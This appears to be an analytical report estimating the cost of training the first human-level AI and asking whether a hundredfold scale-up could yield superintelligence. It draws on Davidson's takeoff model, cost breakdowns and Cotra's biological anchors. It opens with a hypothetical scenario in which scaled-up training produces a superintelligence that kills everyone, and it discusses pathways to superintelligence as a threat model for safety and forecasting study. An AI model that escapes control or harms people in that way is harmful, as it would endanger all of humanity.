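# What the first human-level AI would cost, and whether $10 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion changes what follows

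## Why the price of the first human-level AI matters

A human-level AI is a system that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Much of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its price is what a developer has to spend, mostly on computing, to produce the first one. Nobody knows that figure, but it matters because it affects whether the developer can afford to try again on a far larger scale. If the first system takes about as much money as anyone can raise, the developer will have to find another way to make further progress.

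Suppose a company spends $10 billion training an AI and finds that it has fully human-level abilities. The company decides that something this valuable justifies spending far more, so it takes out a very large loan and repeats the training with $1 trillion, without improving the method. The second system is superintelligent, meaning that it greatly surpasses people at practically every cognitive task, and it kills everyone. Many accounts of a fast passage from human level to superintelligence rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems better. In this scenario, the company reaches superintelligence without that process, just by spending more on training.

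The person who posed this scenario as a question in 2025 thought its assumptions fairly unlikely, though not crazy. Their answer was that the scenario could still work if the first human-level AI cost $100 billion, but probably not if it cost $1 trillion. Another doubt was that even a hundredfold or thousandfold rise in spending might not turn a human-level system into a superintelligent one, although nobody can firmly rule that out, since nobody knows how clever an AI has to be before it threatens humanity. AI companies have also said they plan to spend their money on other things. However, an AI that can replace human workers earns far more than one that cannot, so a sudden increase in spending that made no commercial sense before human level might make sense just after it.

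### Headroom

The price of the first human-level AI affects what follows because it determines the headroom, which is the largest budget anyone could both raise and turn into working computers, divided by the budget that produced that first AI. If the largest possible budget is $1 trillion, a first price of $10 billion leaves headroom of 100, $100 billion leaves 10, and $1 trillion leaves 1, meaning that nobody could spend more than the first project did.

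The ceiling on spending is uncertain, but the world's output limits it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, puts that output at about $100 trillion a year. Repeating a $100 billion project at a hundred times the cost would take a tenth of a year's output, and doing the same with a $1 trillion project would take all of it.

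The same study contains the most careful version of the headroom argument, applied to the period before AI reaches human level. Davidson asks how long it would take to go from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can perform all of them. In his model, progress depends on the product of algorithm quality, computation per dollar, and spending on the largest training project. The first two depend on research, which takes time, but spending can jump as soon as someone commits the money, provided the chips exist.

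In a simple version of the model, which leaves out any help from AI itself, the product grows about fivefold a year at first. Growth slows to about two and a half times a year once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that goes to the largest project. If AI is easy to develop, that share is still small when the critical period begins, so developers have a lot of room to raise it. Many of the simulated cases in which the whole passage takes less than a year combine a short distance to cover with plenty of chips that the largest project isn't yet using.

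Davidson's result stops at human-level AI, so it does not forecast the $1 trillion repeat. He expects superintelligence less than a year after human-level AI, but mainly because the new systems would speed up research on algorithms. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists scaling up a human-level system and recursive improvement as separate possible pathways to superintelligence. It also lists new technical paradigms and large collectives of AI agents, and notes that several of these four pathways could run at once.

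Their growth figures also show how abrupt the repeat would be, since the company in the scenario makes a hundredfold increase in one decision. Over the past decade, the computation in the largest training projects grew about fourfold a year, so a hundredfold increase took a little over three years. Investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year, a pace at which the same increase takes five years.

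Headroom is related to an older idea, hardware overhang, which is the stock of computing power on which a newly invented AI could suddenly run. Some people worried about AI used to argue for developing it as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems would always need nearly all the world's hardware and no single breakthrough could unleash thousands of very fast AIs at once. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects that advice as suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe. Overhang covers only chips that already exist, while headroom also includes money and the chips, buildings and power plants it could pay for, so a company with plenty of headroom might still have to wait years for them to be built.

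### Training a model and running it

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, very large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. A language model takes in a passage of text and predicts what comes next. Training begins with parameters set more or less at random. The computer feeds in a passage, compares the network's prediction with the word that followed, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that would improve the prediction. Developers call this stage pretraining, and it repeats these steps across trillions of words. In a later stage, developers give the model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer, and adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

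Training a model consists of arithmetic. Each addition or multiplication is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. ("Compute" means computation as a resource that a company can buy.) Training compute rises with the number of parameters, because a larger network needs more operations for each word, and with the number of words in the training text.

More compute has tended to give better models because it allows larger networks, which can hold more patterns and combine them in more ways, and more training text, which gives them more patterns to find. The improvement has been regular enough for researchers to fit curves to it, called scaling laws. Genewein and colleagues describe these as highly predictive over a limited range, but point to cases where simple versions break down. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built its product line on this regularity.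 According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models, except GPT-5. Going from $10 billion to $1 trillion is also a hundredfold increase, about the size of one traditional GPT generation. The industry has taken steps of that size before, but always from a far less expensive starting point.

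The final training run produces the finished model. Developers first do many smaller runs to try out ideas and check that the big run will not fail. Epoch AI counts these separately from the final run in its estimate of how OpenAI spent its 2024 computing budget. The distinction matters to the scenario because a company that merely repeats its training already has a recipe and might hope to skip the experiments, though a run a hundred times larger would probably need its own trials.

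Running a finished model, called inference, is a separate expense from training. The parameters stay fixed, and the computer does only the arithmetic needed to answer each request. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses it. The two can look very different in the accounts. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI probably earns a decent gross margin on running its models, before counting research and development costs.

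Inference affects the price of human-level AI in two ways. Models often do better when they spend longer working on a problem, so a system might match people only at a running cost nobody would pay. A single copy also replaces very few workers, so Davidson distinguishes AI that could *perform* a task from AI that could *automate* it. Automating a task requires enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it now.

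### Where the bar for human level stands

Any price depends on what the system has to be able to do, and forecasters have set the bar in quite different places.

Davidson's definition is among the most demanding in the range of tasks it covers. An AI, or a group of narrow AIs working together, qualifies if it could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, including a plumber making sense of what is under the sink. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their work, and could make them within a year if they prioritised them.

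The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a standard that requires less coverage but more skill. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, which excludes a system that can do everything but is far too expensive to run. The institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects the agreement to come in 2050.

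Other definitions cover only "most" work. OpenAI's charter, which Business Standard quotes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares predictions of when machines could do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. A system could meet either standard and still leave a large minority of tasks to humans.

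Some definitions of human-level AI use a test as the bar. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to unmask the machine, and the human it competes with is in the top 5% and can call on experts. The prediction site Metaculus has a question that combines several tests, which *Shrinking AGI timelines* (80,000 Hours) criticises as both too strict and too lenient. The question includes robotics, which an AI could lack and still do remote jobs or help with science. It also leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, so a model could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Tests are useful because people can tell when a system has passed, but the price of passing may be a poor guide to the price of the abilities the test is meant to represent.

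The price depends on how human-level AI is defined. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much *effective* compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) as AI able to perform 20% of them, though he considers anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. If the 20% system cost $100 million to train, the full system, with the same algorithms and chips, would cost $1 trillion on his best guess and $1 billion at the low end of his range. At the high end it would cost $10 quadrillion, more than anyone could pay. Developers would have years between the two systems to find cheaper methods, so the actual cost should be lower. Even so, the choice of definition could easily account for the difference between $10 billion and $1 trillion.

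A looser definition of human-level AI also supports the scenario less than it seems to. It lowers the price of the first system, which leaves more room to increase spending afterwards, but that system is further from superintelligence. On Davidson's best guess, a company that called its AI human-level once it could do 20% of tasks, and then spent a hundred times more, would be only halfway, in orders of magnitude, to a system that could do the rest. A low price is therefore alarming mainly if the definition of human-level is strict.

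### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The definition of AGI became a practical question in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He was less definite when asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI. He said that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (report quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

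<!-- Correction: the marker on "Siegler (2026)" just above should carry the label S3, not S18. -->

Siegler concludes that the term "AGI" has become marketing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly made a similar point days earlier, calling AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived but gave no definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that such announcements confuse the debate and that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions (Expansión, *La AGI ha llegado*, 2026).

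Much of the argument depended on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves its internal reasoning from one step to the next. In the second set-up, at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

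ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It calls the result meaningful progress but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them in the standard set-up too.

Other assessors disagree about whether Astra is AGI because they define the term differently. Diario TI, in *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, reports that analysts at the research firm Forrester class Astra as an early form of "competent" AGI, though they concede that it retains what it learns only for a session and collaborates unreliably. The AGI Society finds that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra is AGI.

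The scores most relevant to a definition of human-level AI based on work are less impressive than the puzzle results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks. Neither figure is a share of the economy's tasks, and test designers deliberately pick hard cases. Still, the scores are hard to reconcile with a system that can do nearly all cognitive work, so Astra probably does not meet that definition. Someone who accepts a looser one should conclude that OpenAI has already paid the price of the first human-level AI, and that the hundredfold repeat is a decision to make now.

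Everyone else has to estimate the price. This report first defines what counts as cost, then estimates how much computation a human-level system needs and what that computation costs in dollars, using the trend in developers' spending as a check. It then considers the limits on a repeat: what a hundred times more computation would achieve, how quickly money can be turned into working chips, and who could and would pay. Finally, it accounts for progress that needs no new spending, then works through the $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion cases.

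## Deciding what counts as the cost

The cost of an AI model can mean the cost of the computer time used in its final training run or the cost of buying the computers, and the second figure can be twenty times the first. The $10 billion in the scenario could be either. If it is the cost of the run, the developer needed a data centre worth around $150 billion. If it is the cost of the data centre, the run cost less than $1 billion, which is not much more than OpenAI probably spent on the training run for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025.

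### Five boundaries

The *run price* is what the final training run would cost if the developer rented the computer time at a rate that just covered the owner's expenses. It is useful for comparing models because it leaves out most of what is specific to one company's research and financing. It is also useful to a developer that already has the machines and wants to know what a second run would take away from other work.

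*R&D compute* is all the computer time a developer uses for experiments, training and internal work, but not for serving customers. It is the figure to use when estimating what it takes to discover how to build a model. Companies that report it at all usually give a yearly total, which rarely covers just one model.

*Total development cost* also includes the pay of researchers and engineers, much of it in company shares. An investor needs this figure to judge whether a project paid for itself, and a newcomer needs it because it has to hire a whole team.

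The *system price* is the cost of building the training system, meaning the chips, networking, buildings, power and cooling that must exist before a run can start. It determines who can attempt the run, because somebody has to pay for most of these things in advance.

*Industry-wide capital spending* is what all companies together spend on data centres and chips in a year. Epoch AI puts the total for AI close to $1 trillion. This total limits how large a system anyone could build quickly, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a single model, because Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the most advanced systems.

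These prices overlap, so adding them counts the same chips more than once. The final training run is part of a developer's R&D compute, and it also uses up part of the training system's working life.

### GPT-4 at four prices

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how widely cost figures can vary. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates its cost in several ways. For the final training run, the paper starts with the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, and assumes that this equipment loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. It counts only the value lost while the equipment was being used for the run, a method called amortization, and adds the cost of electricity, for a total of $40 million.

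Cottier and colleagues also tried a simpler method, multiplying the hours of chip time by the prices that cloud companies advertise. This gives figures about twice as high across the models in the study. They expect it to overestimate the cost, because the leading developers usually own their machines or have negotiated private rental deals.

Cottier and colleagues assumed, based on what other developers had disclosed, that a whole project, including experiments, failed attempts and testing, takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run. Including all of that raises the hardware cost of GPT-4 to $90 million.

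The next cost is staff. OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4. The study assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the project, and that a full-time employee cost a median of $330,000 a year. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total in the four projects it examined this closely, so $90 million of hardware implies a total of about $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4.

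Buying the hardware outright would have cost $800 million.

| What the price covers | Price of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run: hardware amortization and electricity | $40 million |
| Hardware amortization for the whole project | $90 million |
| Whole project, with electricity and staff | about $140–190 million |
| Purchase of the hardware for the final run | $800 million |

Even the last figure is less than the price of a full system, because it excludes the buildings and their power supply. The $800 million and the $40 million are both figures for the same machines, which remained available for other work after the run.

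The study is also the usual source for the breakdown of development costs. The 2024 summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, gives hardware 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. (A later revision of the full paper lowered the top of the hardware range to 64%.) These shares are now dated, since they come from just four models, the newest of which was Google's Gemini Ultra of late 2023. The staff share is also uncertain, because the researchers had to guess how much time each listed contributor had spent. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, at 49%, which the study treats as unusual, partly because Google makes its own chips and so gets its hardware cheaply.

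### From the run price to the system price

One person who answered the 2025 question about the $10 billion scenario objected that nobody could really buy a training run for the price of the run alone. They estimated that the final pretraining run of the largest models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cost about $500 million. That is plausible, at least for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply a total between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, and their midpoints give about $480 million.

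The company needs the machines before it can carry out such a run. An owner who rents out chips at a break-even rate has to recover their price within a few years, before newer chips make them uncompetitive or constant use wears them out. If that period is three years, a run of three and a half months takes up about a tenth of it, so the equipment costs about ten times as much as the run. The buildings, power supply and cooling are extra. A developer can't simply put the new machines in an old data centre, because each rack needs far more power and cooling than older racks did. The reply put this extra expense at about half the cost of the equipment. The whole system therefore costs about 15 times as much as the run, so somebody has to raise roughly $7 billion to carry out a $500 million run.

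The same reply applied the reasoning to Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas that OpenAI uses. It put the cost of the whole site at $40–45 billion, including about $27 billion for computing equipment and $15 billion for buildings, power and cooling. Using the site for a run of three to four months would cost about $3 billion, so the site again costs roughly 15 times as much as the run. The writer called the $3 billion "somewhat meaningless", because the developer still needs someone to finance the whole site and will also spend more than $3 billion on the experiments that make the run work.

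Figures that Epoch AI has since published support the 50% for buildings, power and cooling. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion for each gigawatt of power that the servers can draw, of which $30 billion goes on computing equipment and $14 billion, or 47% as much, on everything else.

The price of Abilene itself looks too high. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026, puts the completed site at $31.2 billion, with 824 megawatts for computing equipment. This is also an estimate, not a figure from anyone's accounts. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute applies cost models to what it finds in satellite images, permits and company statements. But even at the typical $44 billion per gigawatt, a site of this size would cost about $36 billion.

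To calculate the cost of the run from the price of the system, we need the yearly cost of owning the site. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, maintenance, taxes and the cost of capital. This figure depends heavily on how long the computing equipment lasts. It rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The table scales these amounts down to Abilene's 824 megawatts and compares them with the $31.2 billion system price.

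| Life of the computing equipment | Yearly cost of owning Abilene | Price of a run of three to four months | System price divided by run price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $10.7 billion | $2.7–3.6 billion | 9–12 |
| Epoch AI's central assumption | $7.0 billion | $1.8–2.3 billion | 13–18 |
| Seven years | $5.8 billion | $1.4–1.9 billion | 16–22 |

A ratio of 15 is still defensible, as is anything from about 10 to 20. The reply's $3 billion run fits an equipment life of about three years, and on that assumption Epoch AI's lower cost estimate for Abilene is only about ten times the cost of the run. For GPT-4 the ratio was 20 even without counting the buildings. Cottier and colleagues point out that the ratio depends on when a developer trains a model and for how long. Across their sample, the hardware cost between ten and a hundred times as much as the run.

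Training for seven months instead of three and a half doubles the price of the run but doesn't change the price of the system, so the ratio of system price to run price halves. A developer that already has its system can therefore do a somewhat larger run by training for longer. It can't do a much larger one this way, because a run a hundred times the size of a three-and-a-half-month run would take 29 years on the same system.

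The reply also argued that cloud companies would charge much more than the break-even rate and would not supply enough machines for a frontier run. That argument has held up less well, because developers began renting from each other on a huge scale in 2026. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centres, and either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice. By the autumn the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Four months at that rate would cost about $12 billion. If the machines could all work on one model, a developer could rent enough capacity for a $10 billion run without building its own data centres.

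Renting helps with the first human-level AI much more than with the repeat. Anthropic can rent Colossus because SpaceX has already paid to build it. Nobody has built a system a hundred times larger to rent out, so someone has to pay the system price for the repeat.

The headroom calculation should therefore use system prices on both sides. Suppose the first human-level AI has a run price of $10 billion. At a ratio of 15, its system costs $150 billion, and a system a hundred times larger costs $15 trillion, or about 15% of a year's world output on Davidson's figure. If the $10 billion is the system price, the larger system costs $1 trillion. The scenario describes a company that raises $1 trillion and gets a hundred times more computation, which is only possible if the $10 billion is the system price.

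### How much goes on experiments

The price of the training run also leaves out most of what a developer spends on computing for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. The estimate is based on documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so it includes projections for the last months of the year. The documents listed training and research separately, but Epoch AI combined them because it didn't know how OpenAI distinguished the two.

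Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final runs that produced OpenAI's released models accounted for 9.6% of this total. They also calculated this share for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the computation used to train each published model, and matched each period of spending with the models released about three months later. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's.

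The error bars are wide. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The percentages also measure spending, and a dollar buys less computation in experiments than in a final run because experimental jobs fail or leave chips idle more often. Still, all three companies spent most of their research computing budgets on something other than the models they released, even though OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times larger than either of the others.

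The first human-level AI will probably cost several times the price of its final training run, since its developer also has to pay for the experiments that lead up to it. But the developer could later put the large amount of computing power used for those experiments to other uses. A company that devotes a tenth of its R&D compute to final runs could do a run about ten times larger within the same annual budget, provided that it gave up a year of experiments and could make all the machines work on a single job. A company might want to do this right after training a human-level AI.

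Spending on R&D compute since 2024 is harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its budget for the year before. That total includes compute for serving customers, so it can't be compared directly with the $5 billion.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for its planned share sale is much better evidence than what was available before. Most earlier figures for a leading developer came from leaks or outsiders' estimates. The prospectus gives the company's own figures, though half-year and quarterly accounts are usually unaudited, unlike full-year accounts.

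In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which only $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware allows up to $640 million more for free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and internal use, though this figure is the outlet's estimate and does not appear in the prospectus.

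Anthropic amended the document on November 2 to add the third quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports compute and infrastructure costs of $18.81 billion for the first nine months of the year. The third quarter therefore accounted for about $9.9 billion, more than the first two quarters combined. About $5 billion of the quarter's expenses went to short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under Anthropic's long contracts. A dollar of compute spending therefore bought less computation in the third quarter than in the second, so converting these sums into FLOP at a constant price will give the wrong answer.

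The accounts also partly update the 2024 cost breakdown. Compute and infrastructure made up 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 and 55% in the first nine months of 2026. In the 2024 study, hardware and energy made up half to three-quarters of development costs. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Anthropic's expenses include serving customers, paying fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and a $2 billion charge for its donation programme. The accounts do set a ceiling on staff costs, because salaries and shares for all employees have to fit, alongside those other items, within the 42% of 2025 spending that did not go on computing.

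These figures don't include a price for any single model. Anthropic treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it divides the bill between training, research and serving. Applying Denain and Wu's shares to the $5.93 billion gives $0.6–1.3 billion for all the final training runs of that half-year. But those shares come from other companies in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's may be quite different.

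In 2024, a developer's R&D compute was a reasonable rough guide to the scale of its training, but it becomes less reliable as AI systems take over more of the research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The computer time Claude spends on this work counts as R&D compute, just as training does. Anthropic's R&D compute could therefore double because its engineers were using more AI assistance, without any training run getting larger.

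Anthropic's accounts don't show the price of the computing systems it uses either. The company rents or leases most of its computing power and records the expense as the capacity becomes available, so the full cost of the buildings and chips falls mostly on companies such as Amazon, Google and SpaceX. A developer's annual computing bill can therefore be much smaller than the price of the systems it relies on.

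### DeepSeek's $6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost under $6 million. The figure covered one training run, with the chips valued at a rental price. It left out earlier research and experiments, staff and the purchase of the machines. In the best-known mistake about these boundaries, many people took the figure for the full cost of building a competitive AI model and concluded that American companies had wasted billions.

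DeepSeek's training run was 7 to 13 times cheaper than GPT-4's final run, which cost $40 million, or perhaps $80 million at cloud prices. DeepSeek's model looks about 800 times cheaper only when that single run is compared with the $5 billion that OpenAI, a much larger company, spent on R&D compute in all of 2024. Comparing one run with another is fairer and still shows a large saving, but DeepSeek trained its model about two years after GPT-4, when chips and methods had both improved.

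A newcomer with $6 million also could not have done the same. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu examined, DeepSeek would have spent $27–63 million on R&D compute. Going by the ratios above, the chips would have cost at least tens of millions of dollars.

The confusion does reflect a real saving, however. A developer that follows others can skip many of the experiments the leaders paid for, because it can learn from their publications, train on their models' output, or simply know that something is possible. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to use a larger share of their R&D compute for final runs. In their figures, MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not, so the question remains open.

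The company in the scenario would be better placed than any follower because it already has its own recipe. A figure like DeepSeek's, which covers only the training run, badly understates the cost of producing the first human-level AI, but it is about right for a second run of the same size on the same machines. For a run a hundred times larger, the company would also have to obtain more machines.

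## Estimating how much computation is needed

Nobody can calculate directly how many FLOP it takes to train a human-level AI, because nobody has trained one. The human brain is the only clear example of a system with the required abilities, so most estimates start with the computation a brain does and adjust for the ways in which training a machine differs from raising a person. The results range from about 10²³ FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, to 10⁴¹. (The raised number is the count of zeros after the one, so each step up is a tenfold increase.)

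Most later work builds on an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*, this means a model whose copies would together change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. That standard differs from human-level AI, but Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, so her figures are a reasonable guide to both.

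### From the brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as much because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. The resulting 10¹⁶ FLOP is the computation for one *subjective second*, the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in a second. For text, this is three or four words.

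The 10¹⁶ figure covers only running the system. The computation needed to train it also depends on how much experience it needs, and Cotra considered six possible answers, which she called anchors.

Under the *lifetime anchor*, a machine learns about as efficiently as a child. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and in that time the brain does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, to 10²⁷. GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text without matching people, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physics, which a machine would have to learn.

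The three *neural network anchors* use the brain only to set the size of the model. A network that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, if it uses them about as often as existing networks do. Larger networks need more training examples. Extrapolating from the scaling laws known in 2020, Cotra estimated that a network of this size would need about 22 trillion examples.

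The examples can be short or long. Cotra's *effective horizon length* is roughly the amount of subjective time that has to pass before training can show whether a change has made the model better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, that takes about a second. When it makes decisions whose results appear only much later, it could take years. The three quantities multiply together:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

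With a typical short horizon of 32 seconds, this gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to Cotra's median of 10³¹. Her median is 3 × 10³⁴ for the medium horizon, typically about nine hours, and 10³⁸ for the long horizon, typically about a year. The medians don't rise exactly in proportion to the horizon because she worked with probability distributions.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. The horizon could be short if most of what a model needs for long tasks can be learned from short ones. A customer service call lasts several minutes, but much of the difficulty is in producing sensible English, which a model can practise one word at a time. But some abilities, such as mastering a complicated new skill over several months, may improve only with practice on that timescale, which would make the horizon long. Even a small amount of such practice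 would account for most of the computation. If one example in a hundred lasts a year, the average example lasts at least 3.65 days, however short the others are.

The *genome anchor* replaces the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters with 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched through genomes that code for brains, a much smaller set than all possible brains, and researchers might be able to do the same. Each training example would still have to last for years, because a genome's success depends on the life of the animal that carries it. The median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a compact network. Mouse genomes are about as large as ours. By the same reasoning, a model the size of a mouse's brain that could quickly learn new video games would have cost about $2 million to train in 2020, but nobody had built one.

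The *evolution anchor* counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average of 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each performing 10,000 FLOP per second, about what she attributes to a nematode worm. Over 10¹⁶ seconds this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. A computer that repeated the process would also have to simulate the animals' environment, which could add many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But engineers could take shortcuts that evolution could not, such as using smaller populations.

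| Anchor | Median requirement, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | no figure | 10% |

Cotra's final adjustment raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to the 10²⁸ FLOP shown in the table. She ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, so she reasoned that if a somewhat larger run could have produced a transformative model, some company would already have paid for it.

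Cotra puts four-fifths of the weight on anchors with medians of at least 3 × 10³³ or on the possibility that the requirement exceeds every anchor. But the weights are her judgements about which comparison fits best, and the anchors cover such a wide range that small changes in weight can move the result by several orders of magnitude.

### How Cotra and Davidson revised the estimate

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050, up from about 8% and 47% in Cotra's 2020 model. The chances rose partly because she now thought that AI able to do most of the work of AI research would be enough, since it would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Such an AI falls short of human level as defined here, so the estimated price of human-level AI fell by less than the new probabilities suggest.

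Cotra also gave more weight to short horizons, including the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of the brain would be enough. Such a model would have a horizon of about one second, which lowers the short-horizon calculation from 7 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But the 2022 Chinchilla study found that efficient training needs far more data per parameter than researchers had thought. If the model needs as many parameters as Cotra assumed, it also needs more than a hundred times as many examples, which raises the calculation by more than the shorter horizon lowers it.

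A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* found this odd, because learning how to train better models on the same budget should bring human-level AI closer. In Cotra's model it delays human-level AI, because she bases the size of the network on the brain and then estimates how much data a network of that size needs. Another commenter questioned whether the brain is a good guide to size. An animal can get more experience only by living longer or taking in information faster, so evolution may have produced larger brains to make up for limited data. A machine with more data could then be smaller and need less computation.

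Using her new, lower bar for transformative AI, Cotra also guessed that there was about a 15% chance of training it for less than $10 billion.

Davidson adopted Cotra's original distribution in 2023. His best guess is that AI that can perform all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He means that experts in 2020, given that much computing power, could have designed a successful training run after two to five years of experiments. He counts later improvements in algorithms as extra effective compute.

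In the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson also considers a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP. With this median, he gives about a 40% chance that AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than a year, compared with about 25% with his higher usual median. He finds it hard to make this transition last more than ten years unless the requirement is at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

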